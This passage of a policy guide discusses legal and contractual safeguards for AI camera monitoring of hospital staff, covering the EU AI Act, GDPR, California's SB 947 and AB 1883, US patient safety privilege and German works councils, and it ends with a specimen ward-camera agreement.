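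Where the rules do apply, hospitals will generally have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. This seems to conflict with early deletion, but a log of how the software operated doesn't have to contain images or names. Hospitals should ask vendors to keep that information separate from the log, which could otherwise become the record of individuals they meant to avoid.

Equipment can also collect more than the agreement allows. An engineer might switch a camera from depth images to ordinary video, or an update might turn on tracking of individuals. After every update, the hospital should check what the system stores.

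Privacy laws may exempt healthcare in situations where staff expect protection. Illinois has a strict law that lets people sue over the handling of their fingerprints and other biometric data. In 2023, the state's Supreme Court held that the law did not cover hospital workers' fingerprint scans on drug cabinets, because the hospitals had collected them for healthcare treatment, payment or operations.

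#### Inferring emotions

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. Software that judges a nurse's mood from her tone of voice could therefore be illegal, while software that examines only a written transcript may be allowed.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines interpret the safety exception narrowly and reject general monitoring of stress at work. That would weaken a hospital's case for using the exception on the grounds that calm staff make fewer mistakes. The Act does not treat physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, so the ban does not automatically cover a camera that detects a drowsy surgeon, though such monitoring would still be very intrusive.

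California's ban covers any AI surveillance tool that recognises, infers or predicts emotional states, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026). It is not limited to biometric data, so it could apply to software that analyses a nurse's choice of words. A badly written exception says that the ban does not stop an employer using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise" if the tool does not do what the law prohibits. An employer could read this as permission to infer emotions for safety reasons. Staff could reply that even a safety tool must not infer emotions, and courts may have to decide which reading is correct.

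Employers could also claim that an empathy score measures how a nurse communicates, not what she feels. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser, told Johnson that her hoarse voice had made her struggle with technology that scores her empathy. Whatever the employer calls the score, a tool that scores a hoarse voice as cold will treat some staff unfairly, so an agreement should explicitly ban scoring of tone and empathy.

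It should also ban recognising people by how they walk, because colleagues or another program might identify someone even from a faceless moving skeleton. An earlier version of California's AB 1883 prohibited inferences based on gait, according to an analysis for the state Assembly, but the final law does not.

*California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces a ban on surveillance in bathrooms. The ban may be hard to follow in hospitals where nurses wear location badges all day, including when they use the toilet. Hospitals should check whether the badges record bathroom visits and switch off any sensors that do.

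### Keeping results from managers

The people who check safety data should not also decide a nurse's shifts, pay or promotion. An infection prevention team could use the detailed records to investigate problems, while ward managers receive only group totals. This would remove the main practical way a safety lapse could lead to a poor appraisal.

The GDPR requires employers to keep personal data secure, which includes limiting who can open it, but it does not require this particular separation. The best parallel is NASA's handling of pilots' incident reports, but nobody has measured how clinical staff respond to a similar separation in a monitoring system.

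Separation can easily fail without a technical breach. A manager whose pay depends on the ward's rate might ask the infection prevention nurse which staff are lowering it, so the agreement should prohibit asking for names as well as looking them up. In a small hospital, the same person may hold both jobs, and the hospital may need to send detailed data to an outside body.

#### Patient safety privilege in the United States

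In the US, separating safety data can also help keep it out of lawsuits. Under the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can share safety information with an approved patient safety organisation, an outside body that analyses it. Material a hospital prepares for this purpose is privileged, so courts generally cannot force the hospital to disclose it. Stanford believes this kind of federal privilege protects its operating room recordings from lawsuits.

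The protection depends on how the hospital handles the material. It does not cover patients' original medical records or information that the hospital keeps separately for other reasons. If a hospital also uses the videos to plan operating room schedules, a patient's lawyer could argue that the videos are ordinary business records. Before they start recording, hospitals should decide how the recordings will reach the patient safety organisation.

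Courts have also disagreed over material that state law requires hospitals to keep. In 2017, Florida's Supreme Court ruled that the federal law did not override patients' right under the state constitution to see records of adverse incidents. In criminal cases, a judge can allow disclosure after examining the material in private and finding that it contains important evidence of a crime and that this evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere. States have their own privileges for reviews of doctors' work, but these vary and may not apply in federal court.

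Staff can easily misunderstand the privilege. It mainly limits disclosure outside the hospital, and generally does not stop the hospital from using the material internally, including in a disciplinary case. The Act does prohibit employers from punishing someone for reporting information in good faith so that it can go to a patient safety organisation. But a nurse whose error is recorded by a camera has no such protection unless the hospital's own rules provide it.

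### Notice and explanation

Before launch, staff need to know what the system records, how it reaches its results, who receives them and when the hospital deletes the data. They should also see examples of its mistakes, including any found in the local accuracy test. People tend to view transparent monitoring more favourably, although studies have not shown that it makes them work better.

The GDPR requires employers to tell staff about the purposes, recipients and storage of their data. Staff can ask for a copy of their own data, which employers must normally provide within a month. From December 2027, the AI Act will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. It will also give staff a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the system's results.

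In the US, whether employers must tell staff about monitoring depends heavily on the state. New York employers must tell new staff in writing if they monitor phones, email or internet use, but this rule does not clearly cover a camera over a sink. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center as saying there are "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring by employers. That is close to true for a nurse without a union in a state with no notice law, but it overlooks other states' notice laws and unions' bargaining rights.

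In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, which would have required employers to tell workers before using automated systems to make certain decisions about them. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply to even "the most innocuous tools", according to HR Dive. The bill's successor, SB 947, requires notice only when an employer tells a worker about a disciplinary decision or dismissal that relied primarily on such a system. A nurse could therefore first learn that software was scoring her when she received a warning.

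The notice must be a separate document in plain language and name a person she can contact. She can then ask for "a meaningful, objective description" of her own data. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), a record of the bill's amendments, shows that an earlier version would have given her a copy of the previous 12 months of data. That copy could show that every supposed miss happened at the same dispenser, which a description might leave out. A hospital can offer the full record even if no law requires it.

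California's consumer privacy law also gives employees some rights over their data, but it generally applies to for-profit businesses. Many hospitals are nonprofits, so their staff can't rely on it.

Staff may not be told about new technology even when a contract requires it. The nurses' union contract at Kaiser requires the company to notify the union of new technology, but the union told The Markup that Kaiser sometimes doesn't. The union now asks members to report any new systems they see. Another group of Kaiser unions has a similar "see something, say something" campaign and a committee that discusses AI.

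Staff shouldn't have to discover systems this way. CDF Labor Law advises employers to prepare for SB 947 by listing every tool that scores, ranks, flags, schedules or evaluates workers. A hospital that makes this list can also give it to staff. An earlier version of AB 2575 would have required healthcare employers to provide one every year, but lawmakers removed that requirement before the bill reached the governor.

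### Consultation and agreement

Individual consent is a weak safeguard at work. Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if people can freely refuse, and regulators doubt that most employees can refuse their employer. A nurse may sign a consent form on her first day only because she wants to keep her job. Hospitals therefore usually need another legal basis for processing the data, and they can give staff a real say through elected representatives.

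Hospitals should start with a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR and UK law require when data use is likely to create a high risk to people. Systematic monitoring of employees will often meet that test. The assessment must describe the system, explain why the hospital needs it, identify the risks to staff and set out measures to reduce them. If a high risk remains, the hospital must consult the data protection regulator before it starts monitoring.

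The hospital must also seek the views of staff or their representatives "where appropriate", but it does not need their agreement. A hospital can weaken the process by signing the contract first and then writing an assessment to justify it. Staff representatives should see a draft of the assessment while the hospital can still choose a different system or none at all.

#### Works councils in Germany

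German federal law goes further. It gives works councils, which employees elect, a right of co-determination over technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. Courts apply this to technology that can monitor staff, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. A private hospital with a works council therefore can't avoid the rule by saying that its cameras are only for patient safety.

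If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair makes a binding decision. The works council can also bring in an expert to assess AI, which helps because managers will usually have heard more from the vendor. But these rights apply only where employees have elected a council, and many German hospitals come under different rules because they belong to public authorities or churches.

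It is unclear whether co-determination makes nurses more willing to accept monitoring or to report errors. Researchers could compare hospitals with similar monitoring systems but different agreements. For now, the argument for co-determination is that it lets staff refuse poor terms, which consultation doesn't.

#### Bargaining in the UK and the United States

UK employers have no equivalent duty to agree monitoring with staff, although they must consult union safety representatives about how new technology may affect health and safety. A hospital can still sign a collective agreement with a union, but UK law presumes that the agreement is not legally enforceable unless it is in writing and states that the parties intend it to be.

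In the US, the National Labor Relations Board decided in 1997 that a private employer had to bargain with a union before installing hidden cameras in the workplace. The duty covers staff with a recognised union, but not supervisors. The employer must bargain in good faith but doesn't have to reach agreement. If talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer can often impose its final offer. Public hospitals follow other rules, usually set by their state.

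A union's power over a monitoring system depends heavily on the verb in the contract clause. If the employer must "notify" the union, the union learns what is coming, and if the employer must "consult" it, the union can object. The union can stop the system only if the clause requires it to "agree." Even so, a union can achieve a lot if it hears about a system early. According to The Markup, the California Nurses Association stopped a Kaiser pilot that would have used cameras to replace nurses who sit with confused patients.

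A union contract can waive California's SB 947 if it does so "in clear and unambiguous terms", sets out pay and working conditions, and provides "protection from algorithmic management", which the law does not define. An employer might offer a pay rise in return for a waiver and a vague promise of human oversight. A union would usually do better to keep its rights under the law and negotiate stronger rules. A waiver makes sense only if the contract clearly gives staff more than the law does, for example by banning all disciplinary use of the data.

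Letting individuals opt out can still help where the work allows it. Staff in Ottawa could opt out of surgical recordings, but a nurse can't easily opt out of a ceiling camera that covers her whole ward. This is another reason to collect only group data there.

### Audits and penalties

An audit checks whether the hospital is keeping its promises. Besides reviewing accounts and data exports, the auditor should try to break the rules. For example, she could ask a colleague to pose as a manager and request a nurse's individual results. If the colleague gets them, the safeguard has failed.

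Staff representatives should help choose the auditor and receive the full report at the same time as management. Otherwise, an auditor who wants more work from the hospital has a reason to be lenient. Audits can miss informal misuse, such as a manager watching a screen over someone's shoulder, so staff need a way to report it confidentially.

The largest penalties are in Europe. The maximum fine under the GDPR is €20 million or 4% of an organisation's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For AI that illegally infers emotions, the maximum is generally €35 million or 7%. In 2020, Hamburg's data protection authority fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million for keeping detailed notes on employees' private lives, including illnesses and family problems. Large fines may deter misuse, but regulators can only impose them if they find out about it, and the H&M notes came to light because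 a technical error briefly made them visible across the company.

Public hospitals may face less pressure. The UK's Information Commissioner has preferred to reprimand public bodies rather than fine them, because a fine takes money from the services they provide. This is sensible for patients, but staff lose much of the deterrent that would protect them.

California's SB 947 sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation, and AB 1883 sets one of up to $500. For a single unfair dismissal, $500 would hardly matter to a hospital, but if a call centre illegally inferred the emotions of 1,000 nurses, and a court counted one violation for each nurse, the maximum would be $500,000. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees in some cases, and CDF Labor Law says remedies under SB 947 include giving workers their jobs back.

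Lawmakers weakened enforcement in both bills before passing them. An earlier version of SB 947 let workers sue for damages and required the state's Labor Commissioner to enforce the law. The final version leaves enforcement to public prosecutors and the commissioner, who is no longer required to act. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* shows that the association opposed AB 1883 as part of a coalition and that amendments removed employees' right to sue under that bill too. A nurse with a strong case may therefore have to wait for an official to act.

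A local agreement can provide a quicker remedy. The hospital could withdraw any disciplinary warning based on misused data, delete the data and pay a fixed sum into a staff fund. It should also treat the misuse as misconduct. No study seems to have compared such penalties, but withdrawing the warning at least removes what the manager gained by breaking the rules.

### End dates and stop conditions

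Without an end date, a pilot can become permanent because nobody decides to stop it. The system should switch off on a fixed date unless both sides agree to renew it. The vendor's contract should end on the same date, because managers who have paid for three years are unlikely to stop after one.

Most data protection and employment laws do not set an end date for monitoring. The GDPR requires an employer to review its impact assessment when the risks change, but the employer usually decides when they have changed. In Germany, many rules in a works agreement continue after it expires until a new agreement replaces them. If those rules permit the cameras, the hospital might keep using them after the agreement expires. The agreement should therefore state that permission to run the cameras ends on its last day, while the rules on data already collected continue.

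Stop conditions deal with problems that can't wait for the end date. Each one needs a measure, a limit and someone with the power to switch the system off. A promise to "review any concerns" has none of these. If the intensive care unit in Jerusalem had agreed in advance to stop using its bracelets when their accuracy fell below a set level, it might have removed them before losing so much goodwill.

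The example below is for a hypothetical hospital that wants to put cameras on four wards and has four similar wards for comparison. The example's limits are judgements that no study has tested. They need to catch serious problems without stopping the system every time chance produces a bad result.

In the accuracy test, an observer watches at least 200 completed hand cleanings, and the system fails if it counts more than 8% of them as misses. With exactly 200 cleanings, it fails at 17 or more errors. A system with a true error rate of 5% would fail about one test in 40 by chance, while one with a rate of 10% would fail about four in five. If compliance is 80% and the observer sees 14 opportunities to clean hands an hour, as in the London study, seeing 200 cleanings and 50 misses would take about 18 hours. The hospital could manage that every three months.

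The limit on incident reports per harmful event is less reliable, because even a fall of a third at one hospital could be due to chance. But under the agreement, crossing the limit only pauses the cameras while someone investigates. A pause can reasonably require less evidence than a conclusion that monitoring has silenced staff.

### Specimen agreement for ward cameras

**1. Purpose.** The hospital will use the cameras only to measure and improve hand hygiene on Wards 1 to 4. Any other use requires a new signed agreement.

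**2. Data.** The system will use depth cameras without sound. It will not identify anyone or infer emotions or tiredness from the way people move. It will delete images within one minute and event times within 24 hours. During announced accuracy tests, it may keep event times for seven days.

**3. Results.** Staff and managers will receive the same weekly ward totals at the same time. The hospital will not publish a figure based on fewer than five staff or fewer than 30 hand hygiene opportunities.

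**4. Access.** Only two named members of the infection prevention team and one named vendor engineer may view event times. Nobody may ask them to identify a staff member.

**5. Discipline.** The hospital will not use the system to appraise or discipline staff, or to decide pay or shifts. The only exception is a search for evidence of deliberate harm to a patient. Other evidence must already suggest such harm, and the patient safety director and a staff representative must both approve the search in writing. The search may cover only one patient and at most four hours. The person under investigation will see all the findings before the hospital makes a decision.

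**6. Notice.** At least 30 days before launch, the hospital will give staff one page describing the data, its recipients and the results of the local accuracy test. It will give the same notice of any change.

**7. Audit.** Management and staff representatives will jointly choose an independent auditor. Twice a year, the auditor will check all accounts and exports, and try to identify five volunteers from the stored data. Both sides will receive the full report.

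**8. Misuse.** If anyone uses the data in breach of this agreement, the hospital will delete the data involved, withdraw any resulting warning and pay £5,000 into a staff welfare fund. It will first give the affected person a copy of any data she needs for a complaint or legal claim.

**9. Stop conditions.** The hospital will switch off the cameras within 24 hours if any of these limits is reached.

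| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, every three months, from at least 200 cleans and 50 misses | The system counts more than 8% of cleans as misses, or overlooks more than 30% of misses |
| Privacy, at each audit | The auditor identifies any volunteer |
| Misuse, at any time | Anyone breaches clause 4 or 5 |
| Incident reports per harmful event, after six months | The ratio has fallen by at least a third since before launch, and by less than half as much on the comparison wards |
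| Anonymous staff survey, every three months | More than 20% of respondents say the cameras make them less willing to report an error, or fewer than half of staff reply |

**10. Restart.** The cameras may restart only after management and staff representatives have both signed a written account of the cause and what the hospital has done about it.

**11. End date.** Permission to run the cameras ends after 12 months. The two sides may renew it only if hand rub use per patient has risen by at least 10 percentage points more than on the comparison wards. The rules on existing data still apply after the cameras stop. The hospital will keep anonymous dispenser counts and ward feedback for at least six more months.

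**12. Disputes.** An independent arbitrator will settle any dispute, and both sides will accept the result. Both sides intend this agreement to be legally enforceable.
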